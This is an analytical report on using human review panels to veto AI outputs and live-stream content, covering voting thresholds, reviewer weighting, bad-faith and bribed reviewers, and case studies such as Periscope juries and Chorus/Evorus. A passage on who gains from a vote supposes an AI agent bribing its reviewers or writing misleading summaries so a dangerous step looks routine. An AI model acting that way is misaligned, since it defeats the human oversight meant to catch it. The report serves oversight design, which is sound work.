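Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a panel is right 94.2% of the time on harmful and safe outputs alike. Out of a million outputs, 1,000 are harmful, and the panel blocks 942 of them. It also blocks 5.8% of the 999,000 safe ones, or about 57,900. Only 942 of the roughly 58,900 outputs it blocks, or 1.6%, are harmful.

In general, if b is the *base rate* (the share of all items that are harmful), r the panel's recall and f the share of safe items it wrongly stops, the share of correct vetoes is

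b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Condorcet's theorem still holds here, but accuracy is the wrong measure. A single reviewer who is right 80% of the time would do worse than the panel, since only 0.4% of that reviewer's vetoes would be correct. Yet an operator who never vetoed anything would make far fewer mistakes than either. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule minimizes errors, but the proof assumes both answers are equally likely before anyone votes.

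Vetoes are more likely to be correct when the items have already been flagged as suspicious. If one in ten of those items were harmful, 64% of the same panel's vetoes would be correct. Periscope's juries had this advantage because viewers reported comments before juries voted on them.

Real reviewers also probably miss harmful outputs at a higher rate than they wrongly flag safe ones, because people are less willing to flag anything when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, a majority of five catches 68% of harmful outputs and wrongly stops only about one safe output in 13,000. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, about 90% of the majority's vetoes are correct, but it still misses about a third of harmful outputs.

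But that result depends heavily on the reviewers judging independently. If the five follow a common impression 10% of the time, they all flag one safe output in 500. Recall barely changes, but the share of vetoes that are correct falls from 90% to 25%. So for a veto on rare harm, an operator needs to know how often reviewers raise the same false alarms, which can't be calculated from their average accuracy.

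### Many verdicts on one stream

In the design by Mridha and colleagues, a video passes only if a panel approves every segment. If a panel has a 94.2% chance of approving a safe segment, a video of 30 safe segments has only a 17% chance of passing (0.942³⁰). At the same rate, if an AI agent's task takes 40 harmless steps, there is a 91% chance that a panel wrongly stops at least one of them.

To wrongly reject only 5% of safe 30-segment streams, panels would have to misjudge no more than about one safe segment in 600. That would take 19 independent reviewers per segment if each is right 80% of the time.

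The 83% figure holds only if mistakes on different segments are unrelated. In practice, a panel that mistakes one broadcaster's sarcasm for abuse may do so all evening, while another broadcaster may never trigger a false alarm. When errors cluster like this, fewer safe streams fail overall, but the same broadcasters' streams fail repeatedly.

An operator can also limit the consequences of a single verdict. If the platform drops only the rejected segment, as Freeman's system does, a stream of 30 safe segments loses fewer than two on average. The operator could instead close a stream only after two rejections in a row, which would happen to about 9% of safe 30-segment streams. However, a harmful scene confined to one segment would then never close the stream, and one lasting two segments would close it 89% of the time, compared with almost always if one rejection were enough.

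### Requiring more or fewer votes

A panel can set its threshold above or below one half. This table shows the results of different thresholds for five independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, when one output in 1,000 is harmful.

| Flags needed for a veto | Harmful outputs stopped | Safe outputs stopped | Vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 67% | 0.15% |
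| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.7% | 9.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 51% |

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. After k flags from n such reviewers, the odds that an output is harmful are

b/(1 − b) × (p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ.

If three of five reviewers flag an output, the odds that it is harmful are 4 to 999, so a veto is worthwhile only if letting a harmful output through is at least 250 times as bad as stopping a safe one. That may be true of instructions for making a poison, but it is unlikely to be true of a rude joke. Four flags justify a veto if letting a harmful output through is about 16 times as bad, and five if the two mistakes are about equally bad. With the more cautious reviewers, who flag only 2% of safe outputs, an output with three flags has an 82% chance of being harmful. To set a threshold, an operator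 therefore needs estimates of the base rate of harmful outputs, the reviewers' two error rates, and how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports the same trade-off in practice. It used three AI classifiers to identify who was speaking in recordings of city council meetings. Precision was highest, at 0.930, when both classifiers in a pair had to identify a speaker as a member of the public. Recall was highest, at 0.854, when either classifier in a pair was enough. A majority vote of all three gave the best balance and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best single classifier. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Voting probably gained so little because all three classifiers relied on the same underlying model.

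Changing the threshold takes no extra computing, but it changes how long safe outputs have to wait. Suppose five reviewers need ten seconds each on average, with the same spread of times as in the earlier examples. Letting a single flag veto an output stops nearly all harm, but it is slow as well as disruptive, because the system can't release anything until all five have approved it, which takes 22.8 seconds on average. If a veto has to be unanimous, the system can release an output at the first approval, which takes less than three seconds on average.

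People may also vote differently once they know the voting rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty, but reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight are evenly split. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they acquit a defendant they all believe is guilty. There are good reasons to doubt that real voters do this, and a reviewer with 15 seconds probably won't. A more likely problem, which the encyclopedia also raises, is that people on large panels feel less responsible and make less effort.

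### Giving better reviewers more weight

If some reviewers are known to be better than others, their votes can count for more. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, describe a result that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. When votes are independent and each person's accuracy pᵢ is known, the best weight for a vote is

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

Someone who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41 (using natural logarithms), and someone who is right 95% of the time gets 2.94. On a panel with one such expert and four people at 60%, the expert outweighs the other four together. The weighted panel is therefore right 95% of the time, while a plain majority would be right only 80%. If everyone is equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also proves. *The Majority Vote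 Paradigm Shift* (2025) identifies further conditions under which a plain majority does as well as the best possible rule.

A person's flags and approvals can also have different weights. For the cautious reviewers, a flag has a weight of log(0.60/0.02) = 3.4 and an approval only log(0.98/0.40) = 0.9, because they rarely flag harmless content but approve a lot of harmful content.

The difficulty is finding out how accurate each person is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this without knowing any of the right answers. They had in mind medical records, in which several doctors may record different things about the same patient. The method can start from the majority's answers. It estimates each person's error rates as if those answers were right, uses the error rates to weight the votes and get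 better answers, and repeats until the results stop changing.

This works if people make mistakes independently and there are enough past votes. In simulations with six independent judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that learned weights beat a plain majority when the judges' quality varied, and added little when all of them were good. But when most reviewers miss the same thing, as with the coded insult, the method tends to give less weight to those who catch it. On Kohli's first set of items, where errors were strongly correlated, Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the models by their true accuracy raised it only to 72.2%.

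A reviewer's recall is harder to estimate when harm is rare. Even a rough estimate takes about 20 harmful items. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to judge about 20,000 outputs to see that many, which takes 56 hours at ten seconds each. Test items speed this up for known kinds of harm, but a viewer who joined the stream five minutes ago still has no record.

Skill weighting suits a panel that must decide within seconds, because software can estimate the weights overnight and then apply them instantly.

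### Asking for more votes when the first ones split

Many items don't need five votes. If voters are independent, equally accurate and start with no reason to favour either answer, confidence in the verdict depends only on the margin d between the two sides. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives it as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a 3–2 verdict is no more reliable than a single vote. A 3–0 verdict is right 98.5% of the time, even with two fewer reviewers.

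A *sequential test* collects votes until one side is far enough ahead. Suppose a platform asks two reviewers, accepts their verdict if they agree, and otherwise keeps asking two more until one side leads by two. It will be right 94.1% of the time, about as often as a panel of five, with an average of 2.9 votes per item.

Asking two reviewers first, and more only if they disagree, saves work but takes longer than asking five at once. If each reviewer takes ten seconds on average, waiting for both takes an average of 15 seconds, and because a third of pairs disagree, the average wait for a verdict is 22 seconds. Asking five people at once and stopping when three agree takes 11.8 seconds on average. A platform could fit one round of voting into most chats, but a second round only where users are willing to wait. The delay hardly matters for labels.

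Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin (2012), in *Wisely Using a Budget for Crowdsourcing*, built a system called CrowdSense that combines extra votes with skill weighting. It starts with three reviewers, the two with the best records and one chosen at random so that it keeps learning about the rest. A reviewer's quality score is

Q = (a + K) / (c + 2K),

where c is the number of votes the person has cast and a the number that matched the group's verdict. The constant K keeps newcomers near one half until they have a longer record. The system adds up the quality scores on each side and then checks whether the next-best reviewer, by voting against the leading side, could bring the result close to a tie. If so, it asks that person. If three reviewers with scores of 0.8 agree, it can stop. If they split 2–1, an opposing vote would produce an exact tie, so it asks a fourth.

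On film ratings with 11 reviewers, CrowdSense usually needed only three votes, and it matched the majority of all 11 more often than a rival method that used about twice as many. Six reviewers chosen at random matched that majority 84% of the time. But the comparison favoured selecting good reviewers, because Ertekin and colleagues had added random errors to five of the 11 to make their quality more varied. In two of the other three tests, the "reviewers" were mostly computer programs, and in the third they were patent-search algorithms.

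CrowdSense also predicts what the whole crowd would say, which may be wrong, so its scores have the same weakness as any that reward agreement with the majority. Asking for more votes after a split would not expose shared mistakes either, because people who share a mistake vote the same way. In simulations in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time had at least two members on each side 95% of the time when their errors were independent, and 63% of the time when their errors were strongly correlated.

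When harm is rare, the version that uses the fewest reviewers has one person check every output and calls in four more only after a flag. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, this takes an average of 1.8 reviewers per output instead of five. But if the final verdict is a majority of the five, it stops only 78% of harmful outputs, compared with 94% when all five check everything, because the other four never see what the first reviewer missed.

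### Letting one reviewer lead

Voting can be too slow or too inconsistent when a crowd has to control something continuously. Lasecki, Murray and colleagues tested this in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (2011) with Legion, a system that lets several online workers jointly operate a program on someone else's computer. Workers watch a live video of the screen and press keys, and Legion combines their key presses into one stream of commands. Its fastest average response time was 0.85 seconds, in a test where workers typed the letter they saw.

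In the main experiment, Mechanical Turk workers steered a small robot around obstacles to a tea kettle. The researchers tried five ways of combining the workers' commands, ten times each, and stopped any trial still running after ten minutes.

| Who controlled the robot | Successful trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One worker throughout | 4 of 10 | 56 s |
| Everyone, with all commands carried out | 8 of 10 | 206 s |
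| A weighted vote every second | 8 of 10 | 232 s |
| A random worker, replaced if inactive | 10 of 10 | 166 s |
| A leader chosen by agreement with the crowd | 10 of 10 | 102 s |

Three students in the same building took 46 seconds on average. Single workers were fast when they finished, but most gave up. Voting can produce a path nobody chose. If some people want to steer the robot left around an obstacle and others right, a series of close votes can send it straight into the obstacle. When the task was to copy a table into a spreadsheet, which people can do in any order, voting failed all ten times, and the leader method succeeded nine times.

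Legion chooses the leader by comparing each worker's recent commands with everyone's. After every second, the worker's weight becomes

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × agreement with the crowd,

where α is a number below 1 that determines how quickly old behaviour stops counting. The person with the highest weight controls the robot for the next second, and their commands take effect at once. In early versions, workers could see which command the crowd had chosen, and they began to copy it to raise their scores.

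Reviewers who give a yes-or-no verdict on a finished paragraph aren't choosing between competing routes, as workers steering in Legion were, so the failures of voting there are weak evidence about panels that judge one item at a time. Those failures are more relevant when reviewers correct an AI agent as it works, because a majority might approve half of one plan and half of another. Lasecki and colleagues also warn that putting one worker in control trades trust for speed, and that a slower method may be necessary where errors have consequences. A dishonest worker in that role would be a particular danger.

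One way to limit that risk is to let the leader pause an agent but leave the final veto to a panel. If the leader wrongly pauses 2% of steps and the panel takes 12 seconds to overrule each pause, a 1,000-step task takes four minutes longer. Holding every step for the panel would add more than three hours. However, the agent keeps working while the leader watches, so this suits steps that someone can still undo. The panel also reviews only the steps the leader pauses. If the leader catches 60% of harmful steps and the panel independently confirms 68% of those, together they stop 41% of harmful steps.

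## Reviewers who vote in bad faith

A *bad-faith reviewer* votes for the result they want, regardless of what the content deserves. Careless reviewers also give wrong answers, but they don't favor either result, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time and a panel of five decides by majority vote. The panel is then right 94% of the time. If 20% of reviewers toss a coin instead, that falls to 89%. If the same 20% always vote for the wrong answer, it falls to 75%.

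Whether bad-faith reviewers act alone also matters, because majority voting protects a panel fairly well against one of them but badly against a group. A panel of five with one such member is still right 82% of the time, because only three of the other four need to be right. With two, all three honest members have to be right, which happens 51% of the time, and three who vote together decide every verdict.

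### Hiring strangers to change their answers

A group of reviewers who vote in bad faith does not have to consist of committed troublemakers. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, tested whether they could hire such a group on Mechanical Turk. Their experiments involved 1,140 workers and two tasks, each paying 5 cents, posted under different names so that they seemed to come from unrelated employers. The first task sent workers to the second, which in most versions asked them to type a handwritten word. In the neutral version, workers only had to do the second task as usual and return to click "done", and 73.8% did so.

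In another version, the word was "fun", written so badly that it could also be read as "gun" or "sun", and the first task told workers to type "sun". This time 75.0% completed it, so the instruction didn't put workers off. It also changed the most common answer from "gun" to "sun". These workers may well have thought they were being helpful.

The researchers then used a word that was clearly "length" and again told workers to type "sun". Far fewer took part, and only 28% of those who did typed "sun", while the rest typed "length". If an attacker recruited all five members of a panel and each had a 28% chance of lying, the lie would win a majority only 14% of the time. An attacker would do better with an ambiguous item, where recruits feel no guilt and one changed vote can reverse a 3–2 verdict.

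Reviewers can also misuse what they see. When the second task showed a picture of an obviously fake credit card, 62.1% of workers copied its details back to the first employer, and 32.8% did so when the card looked real. A follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015), again found that about a third of workers would pass on information that looked sensitive, and that higher pay doubled the number. It measured leaks, so it does not show that higher pay would also double false votes.

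For a panel that reads private chatbot conversations, leaks may be the more serious problem. An attacker needs three of five reviewers to win a vote but only one to obtain a secret. If each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of giving in, at least one of the five will do so 87% of the time. Adding reviewers makes it harder to buy a majority but also makes a leak more likely.

### How many bad-faith reviewers a panel can withstand

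If honest reviewers are right with probability p, and a share q of the pool always votes for the wrong answer, a randomly chosen reviewer is right with probability

p(1 − q).

Suppose an honest reviewer votes correctly with probability p = 0.8, and a fraction q = 0.2 of reviewers act in bad faith and always vote for the wrong answer. A randomly chosen reviewer then votes correctly with probability p(1 − q) = 0.64. By Condorcet's formula, the majority of a panel of five is right with probability 0.749, compared with 0.942 when everyone is honest.

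| Bad-faith share of the pool | Average reviewer is right | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 72% | 86% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 64% | 75% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 56% | 61% | 68% | 89% |
| 40% | 48% | 46% | 44% | 34% |

Larger panels help as long as fewer than 37.5% of reviewers vote in bad faith. At that share, the average reviewer is right exactly half the time, and above it, adding reviewers makes the bad-faith voters more likely to decide the outcome.

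An attacker is more likely to want harmful outputs approved, and be happy for safe ones to pass too, than to want the wrong answer every time. If 20% of the pool approves everything, a panel of five stops 75% of harmful outputs, as in the table, but it wrongly vetoes only 3.2% of safe outputs, down from 5.8%. When one output in 1,000 is harmful, the panel's overall accuracy rises from 94.2% to 96.8%, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would think the panel had improved.

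Some ways of saving time also favour cheats, who don't need to read anything before voting. Suppose an operator asks eight people to vote, two of whom are cheats, and counts the first five votes. If all eight are equally fast, the panel is right 72% of the time. If the two cheats always vote first, they cast two of the five counted votes, and accuracy drops to 51%. A minimum wait before voting would remove some of this advantage, though cheats can wait too.

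Having one reviewer check each output and call in four more after a flag is risky for a similar reason, since a single person can let a harmful output through. This arrangement stops 78% of harmful outputs when reviewers are honest, but only 55% when 20% of the pool approves everything.

An attacker may not need to win the vote. Lasecki and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which aims at a particular answer, from disruption, which aims only to prevent a usable one. Disrupters don't have to agree on how to vote. If the system releases content by default at the deadline, they need only accept tasks and never answer.

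### Audiences that choose what they watch

The table assumes that the operator draws reviewers from a pool whose makeup doesn't depend on the item, but live viewers choose which stream to join. If 30 people join a stream with 50 honest viewers to cause trouble, they make up 37.5% of the audience, and a jury drawn from it is no more accurate than a coin toss. The same 30 would hardly matter among 2,000 honest viewers, because it would take 1,200 troublemakers to have that effect. Broadcasters with small audiences are therefore the easiest to overwhelm.

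Critics raised this objection when Periscope introduced flash juries, drawn at random from a comment's audience. Business Insider's *Periscope's unusual new way of tackling trolls could make its abuse problem worse* pointed out that abusers often arrive in large numbers. They could vote to keep abusive comments, or report innocent viewers and then convict them. *Real Time Threats* (Gorwa and Thakur, 2024), a report on safety practices in live streaming, cites research on such crowds, in which malicious users flood into channels to harass streamers, especially women and people from racial minorities.

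False reports are particularly effective because each one goes to a new jury. Suppose 20% of a stream's viewers always vote wrongly, and they report eight harmless comments by the same person. Each jury has a 25% chance of convicting, and two convictions silence the commenter for the rest of the broadcast, so the attackers succeed 64% of the time. With honest juries, eight false reports would silence the person about 7% of the time. A platform can reduce the risk by limiting how often one viewer can report another, but a group can get around the limit by dividing the reports among its members.

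Organised complaints are also a familiar problem outside live streaming. France's broadcasting and online regulator, Arcom, received 112,854 complaints in 2024, up from 31,870 a year earlier. In a 2025 report, the French Senate attributed the rise to a new electronic complaints system, but Arcom also admitted that some complaints were clearly organised and politically directed. The senator who wrote the report described squads of complainants on both sides of politics, but conceded that their share of the complaints was hard to measure.

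Business Insider's other example was a popular but divisive broadcast, such as a speech by Donald Trump, where the majority might silence dissenters. Random selection doesn't prevent this, because a random sample of a partisan audience is also partisan. If 70% of viewers would convict any dissenting comment and the other 30% judge honestly, a jury of five convicts a harmless dissenter 91% of the time. Some of that majority would be acting in good faith because they sincerely find the comment offensive.

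Business Insider acknowledged that the juries might deter trolls, and that broadcasters under attack could switch the juries off. Periscope did not publish results, so it is impossible to tell how often anyone took control of a jury.

### Two audiences that did not stop a broadcast

Viewers can also keep a video from reaching a jury by not reporting it. Sonderby (2019), a senior Facebook lawyer, wrote in *Update on New Zealand* that the Christchurch gunman's video had fewer than 200 views while it was live and that nobody reported it during that time. The first report came 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after the roughly 17-minute broadcast ended. The video had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it. Business Insider reported that a journalist disputed Facebook's account of the reports.

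Someone had also posted a link to the stream on 8chan, a message board known for far-right extremism, so some viewers may have been sympathisers. Others may have left within seconds or called the police instead of reporting the stream to Facebook. Whatever their reasons, if Facebook's account is right, a jury that met only after a report would not have met during the attack.

Facebook's handling of the first report shows how much can depend on the category a viewer picks. Rosen explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company prioritized reports about live videos, but prioritized reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide. The first report gave another reason, so it went through a different procedure. Facebook then reconsidered which categories should get faster review.

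Rosen also rejected a broadcast delay. He argued that it would not solve the problem, given the millions of live videos a day, and that it would slow down viewers' reports and the arrival of emergency services. The argument about slower reports and help applies only if nobody watches during the delay. A panel that saw the video before the public could raise the alarm earlier than viewers do now, but this would require staffing panels for millions of streams.

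In the second case, viewers paid for what they saw. Raphaël Graven, a French streamer known as Jean Pormanove, died in August 2025 during a broadcast of about 300 hours on Kick, an Australian platform. A Paris court later found that since at least December 2024 his channel had shown repeated violence and humiliation inflicted on him and another man, and had encouraged the audience to pay to keep watching (Blocman, 2026, *Death of live streamer on kick.com*). Euronews (2025) reported that viewers sometimes requested and paid for degrading acts, and the Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the promise of more extreme stunts attracted money.

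The autopsy indicated that neither an injury nor another person had caused the death, according to The Republic's *French streamer's on-air death provokes outcry as authorities probe allegations of abuse*. A criminal court in Nice still convicted two men of violence against Graven and gave them suspended sentences, CP24 reported in *French men get suspended jail sentences over livestreamed death* (2026).

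Neither Kick nor the French authorities appear to have published a count of viewers' reports. The online magazine Thred wrote that viewers and advocacy groups had repeatedly raised concerns before the death. Warnings from outside the audience are better documented. The news site Mediapart published an investigation in December 2024, and prosecutors in Nice opened an inquiry that month, according to the government's answer to Villedieu's parliamentary question, *Inaction face aux maltraitances subies par Jean Pormanove*. Villedieu also said that a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'homme, had alerted Arcom.

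*Influence et réseaux sociaux* (Delaporte and Vojetta, 2026), a report to the French government, found that French viewers who wanted to alert the authorities did not know which of several services to contact, and that duplicate reports wasted those services' time. PHAROS, the official site for reporting illegal content, does not handle emergencies and refers people to the police (Service Public, *How to report illegal content published on the internet?*).

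A jury drawn from Graven's audience would probably have included many people who had come for the violence, and viewers who disliked it had good reason to leave. Even a correct verdict would have achieved little unless Kick acted on it. The Paris court found that Kick had known about problems on the channel since at least December 2024 and had not stopped the material from reappearing. In January 2026 the Paris prosecutor, Beccuau (2026), opened a judicial investigation into the company for suspected offences including failure to help a person in danger. The investigation was still under way in September, according to *Ha valaki élő adásban hal meg, kié a felelősség?* (Horváth, 2026).

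### Who gains from a vote on an AI's output

A chatbot's user is in some ways like a paying viewer, because the user asked for the output and usually wants to see it. Someone who requests instructions for a weapon wants the panel to approve them, and someone with an innocent question may want approval just to end the wait. If the user has one of five votes and always approves, the panel stops 82% rather than 94% of the harmful answers that user wants. But the user may be the only person who knows what the question meant, so an operator could let users explain their request or flag an answer without letting them vote to release it.

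If an operator recruits its panel from its other users, people who dislike the chatbot's restrictions have a reason to volunteer. They may sincerely believe that adults should get whatever they ask for. But they would approve outputs that the operator's rules forbid, so for the operator the effect is the same as bad faith.

A company may want to veto a chatbot's criticism of its product, and a political group may want to veto an unwelcome fact. An AI company could benefit from vetoes that make a competitor's service slow and overcautious. Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Dilemma*, used game theory to study rivals who can sabotage each other's crowds, and concluded that attacks are the normal outcome when anyone may join. A mathematical model can't show how often real companies would do this, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't assume an open crowd will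 behave well.

The operator also has a stake in the votes, because it loses customers when a panel blocks or delays too much. It chooses, pays and dismisses the reviewers, and a reviewer who notices that colleagues who veto often get less work may start approving doubtful outputs without anyone asking. Outside auditors could check for this by planting test items that the operator doesn't know about.

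An AI agent under review might itself try to influence the result. An agent that can send messages and spend money could, in principle, offer reviewers something for their approval, and the Mechanical Turk experiments suggest that a few cents and a harmless-sounding request can be enough. Preventing the agent from identifying or contacting its reviewers would help. The agent could still influence them through the material they judge, for example by writing a summary that makes a dangerous step look routine.

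### Reviewers that are really software

In 2014, Lasecki and colleagues considered automated accounts a minor threat to most crowd systems. Judging content took human understanding, so software was fairly easy to detect, and employers could add a CAPTCHA where it wasn't. AI models can now read a paragraph and give a plausible verdict with reasons, so sensible answers no longer show that a person is present. A CAPTCHA at the start of a shift shows at most that a person was present then.

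Software lets one person run many accounts, which makes it much easier to obtain three seats on a panel. The accounts need not cooperate visibly. They can behave like good reviewers for months, then vote dishonestly on a single subject. Counting the accounts that a platform catches would understate the problem, because it leaves out those that pass as human.

Even a well-meaning worker who quietly asks a chatbot for each verdict weakens the panel. Suppose the chatbot and the honest reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and two of five reviewers copy the same chatbot. The panel is then right 90% of the time, the same as a panel of three honest reviewers. If three copy it, the chatbot alone decides every verdict, so the panel is right 80% of the time, although the operator is still paying five people. If the chatbot is the same model that wrote the output, it may also fail to notice its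 own mistakes.

Identical votes can be a sign of bad faith, but honest reviewers also agree on most items, especially when nearly everything is safe. It is a stronger sign when the same accounts make the same unusual mistakes on test items. Very fast answers are also suspicious, though software can easily add a pause. Checking identity documents would make it harder to open many accounts, but it would require collecting sensitive data from volunteers and wouldn't stop a verified person from handing the work to a chatbot.

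### What the defences cost in seconds

The table below gives estimates of how much time each of six defences would add. The estimates use the earlier response times for people on retainer and assume that a reviewer takes about ten seconds to judge an item.

| Defence | Extra wait for the verdict | Other costs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the audience | Well under a second | None |
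| Random selection from a wider pool | 2 to 3 seconds, plus time to learn the context | Reviewers must be on call |
| Account history | Almost none | Newcomers may wait days or weeks before they can vote |
| Test items | None if mixed into other work, or about 10 seconds if a test precedes each vote | About 10 seconds of a reviewer's time per test |
| Hidden votes | None | None |
| Delayed effect | As long as the operator chooses | None |
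| Appeal to a second panel | None for the first verdict | About 12 to 15 seconds to reverse it |

Random selection works best when the pool is much larger than the attacking group. The 30 people who could neutralise a jury in a small stream would make up 1% of a site-wide pool of 3,000, and would hold a majority on about one in 100,000 five-person panels. For this reason, Lasecki and colleagues recommend assigning tasks to workers instead of letting them choose, and note that the operator needs enough tasks that anyone is unlikely to get back to a particular one.

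If software picks the reviewers only after the output exists, and they must vote within 15 seconds, an attacker has almost no time to find and bribe them. The attacker would have to make arrangements in advance with a large part of the pool. Making the votes of a 3,000-person pool no more accurate than a coin toss would take 1,125 people. But reviewers from a wider pool lack the context that Periscope valued, and the time they spend catching up can easily exceed the two or three seconds it takes to call them.

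Requiring accounts to have some history makes banned accounts slower to replace. Gorwa and Thakur describe platforms that require an account to reach a certain age or number of followers before it can broadcast. Twitch lets streamers require a verified phone number or email address from people in the chat. A platform could apply similar rules to voting. Gorwa and Thakur note that nobody has proved that phone checks deter abusers, and that determined abusers can get around them.

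If the operator gives more weight to reviewers with accurate records, an attacker could judge honestly for months and then decide an important verdict alone. Capping each reviewer's weight reduces this risk but gives up some of the benefit of having experts.

Test questions are better at catching careless reviewers than dishonest ones. The biology group Su Lab ran a crowd job to check statements about drugs and diseases, and workers had to get at least 70% right on a set of 52 test questions. If the questions are yes-or-no and the pass mark is also 70%, someone who guesses at random passes a ten-question test 17% of the time and a 20-question test 6% of the time. An honest reviewer who is right 80% of the time fails the shorter test 12% of the time and the longer one 9% of the time.

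*Taking A HIT* (2016) describes how workers on Mechanical Turk lose pay and reputation when an employer rejects their work, and can do little about it. Meanwhile, a reviewer who lies only about one politician or company passes every test on other subjects. To catch that reviewer, the operator would have to guess the target in advance and include test items about it.

Hiding the votes until the panel has finished prevents reviewers from following the early majority, as Legion's workers did. It doesn't stop people from agreeing on their votes beforehand or talking on another site. The operator should also be careful about publishing the vote count, because anyone who paid for a vote can tell from a 5–0 result that the reviewer delivered it. If the operator announces only the verdict, the buyer can't be sure.

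Delaying action on a verdict gives staff time to look for suspicious patterns, such as five votes from accounts created on the same day. But if the delay keeps a violent video up for another 30 seconds in front of 2,000 viewers, it adds 60,000 viewer-seconds of exposure. It makes more sense to delay only the consequences that are hard to reverse. A platform can hide a comment immediately and wait a day before closing the commenter's account. Similarly, an operator can pause an agent immediately and take longer to decide whether to cancel its task.

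An appeal corrects mistakes without slowing the first verdict, but the correction may come too late. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media companies. Its *Rapport sur la transparence* (2026) says that it accepts cases about content removed in the previous six months. By the time an appeal restores a video, the conversation that viewers could have joined may have ended months earlier.

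A second panel can review a veto while the broadcast is still running. If 20% of the pool always votes wrongly, a panel of five wrongly vetoes 25% of safe outputs. Requiring a second, independently drawn panel to confirm every veto reduces that to 6%, but it also reduces the share of harmful outputs stopped from 75% to 56%. If both panels come from the same small audience, the same group can capture both.

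## Crowds that vote on AI-written text

At least two public systems have asked a crowd to vote on AI-written text before users saw it. Evorus, a chat assistant that university researchers launched in 2017, had paid workers vote on replies during live conversations. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds corrections to misleading posts, has accepted AI-written notes since September 2025 and shows them to the public only if enough volunteers rate them helpful. Both systems use hold and release, but Community Notes can hold a note for hours, whereas Evorus had to release replies while the user waited.

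### Chorus, the predecessor of Evorus

Evorus grew out of Chorus, a chat assistant run by people. Several Mechanical Turk workers read the user's message, proposed replies and voted on one another's proposals. The user saw only the winning replies, as if one person had written them. *Chorus* (Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues, 2013) reports a test with 12 users in which a reply needed votes from a majority of the workers connected at the time. Workers earned three cents for writing a reply that reached the user and one cent for voting for it.

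A single worker took 103.4 seconds on average to answer a question, and a third of the single-worker sessions failed. A crowd took 44.6 seconds when it sent replies without a vote and 50.1 seconds when it voted first. Voting therefore added about 5.5 seconds, much less than the crowd saved by having several people look for an answer at once.

The vote also improved what users saw. The crowd accepted 68.6% of messages. The researchers judged 95.6% of those to be on topic, compared with 88.3% of all messages. If all three figures cover the same messages, voting blocked about three quarters of the off-topic messages and a quarter of the on-topic ones. Losing the on-topic ones may have done little harm, since several workers often answer the same question.

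Response times were longer in public use. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2017) describes the first month, in which 59 users held 320 conversations with Chorus. Keeping ten workers on retainer day and night would have cost about $3,500 a month, so the system mostly recruited workers after a user had written. The first reply took 72 seconds on average, and 88% of conversations got one within two minutes. A later version cut the cost of a conversation from about $5.05 to $2.29, but the average wait rose to 110 seconds. *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (2022) cites an average of 88 seconds per turn for the deployed system, which is too slow for a voice assistant. Even so, more than 420 users held over 2,200 sessions with Chorus in two years, according to *On Automating Conversations* (2019).

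The public version lowered the threshold from a majority to 40% of the workers present. When only one or two workers had arrived, they could send replies without a vote. At 40%, contradictory answers can both pass, because two of five workers can approve one answer and another two the opposite. One user who asked who should be the Democratic presidential nominee was told both Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton. Some workers also voted for almost everything, which flooded users with messages.

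### Evorus

Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018), in *Evorus*, added software to this arrangement. Chatbots now proposed replies alongside the workers, and a program cast some of the votes. Workers could see which proposals came from a bot. The system sent a reply to the user as soon as

upvotes − 0.5 × downvotes ≥ 0.4 × active workers,

where the active workers are those in the conversation when someone proposed the reply. A conversation had at most five, which made the threshold 2. Workers automatically voted for their own proposals, so a worker's reply needed only one more vote. With one or two workers present, the threshold was below 1, and the author's own vote was enough.

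Workers could not reject a proposed reply outright. Downvotes raised the number of upvotes it needed, but it stayed open for voting until the workers agreed on a different reply. When that reply went out, the software removed all the remaining proposals.

A downvote could also come too late. If two workers approved a reply and a third objected a moment later, the user had already received it. Suppose a worker proposes a bad reply and each of the four others present has a 20% chance of approving it. If the system waited for all the votes, the Evorus rule would give the same result as a majority vote and send the reply 18% of the time. If the workers vote one after another and the system sends the reply once it reaches the threshold, the reply goes out 28% of the time. The system can safely stop the vote early only once a majority has agreed.

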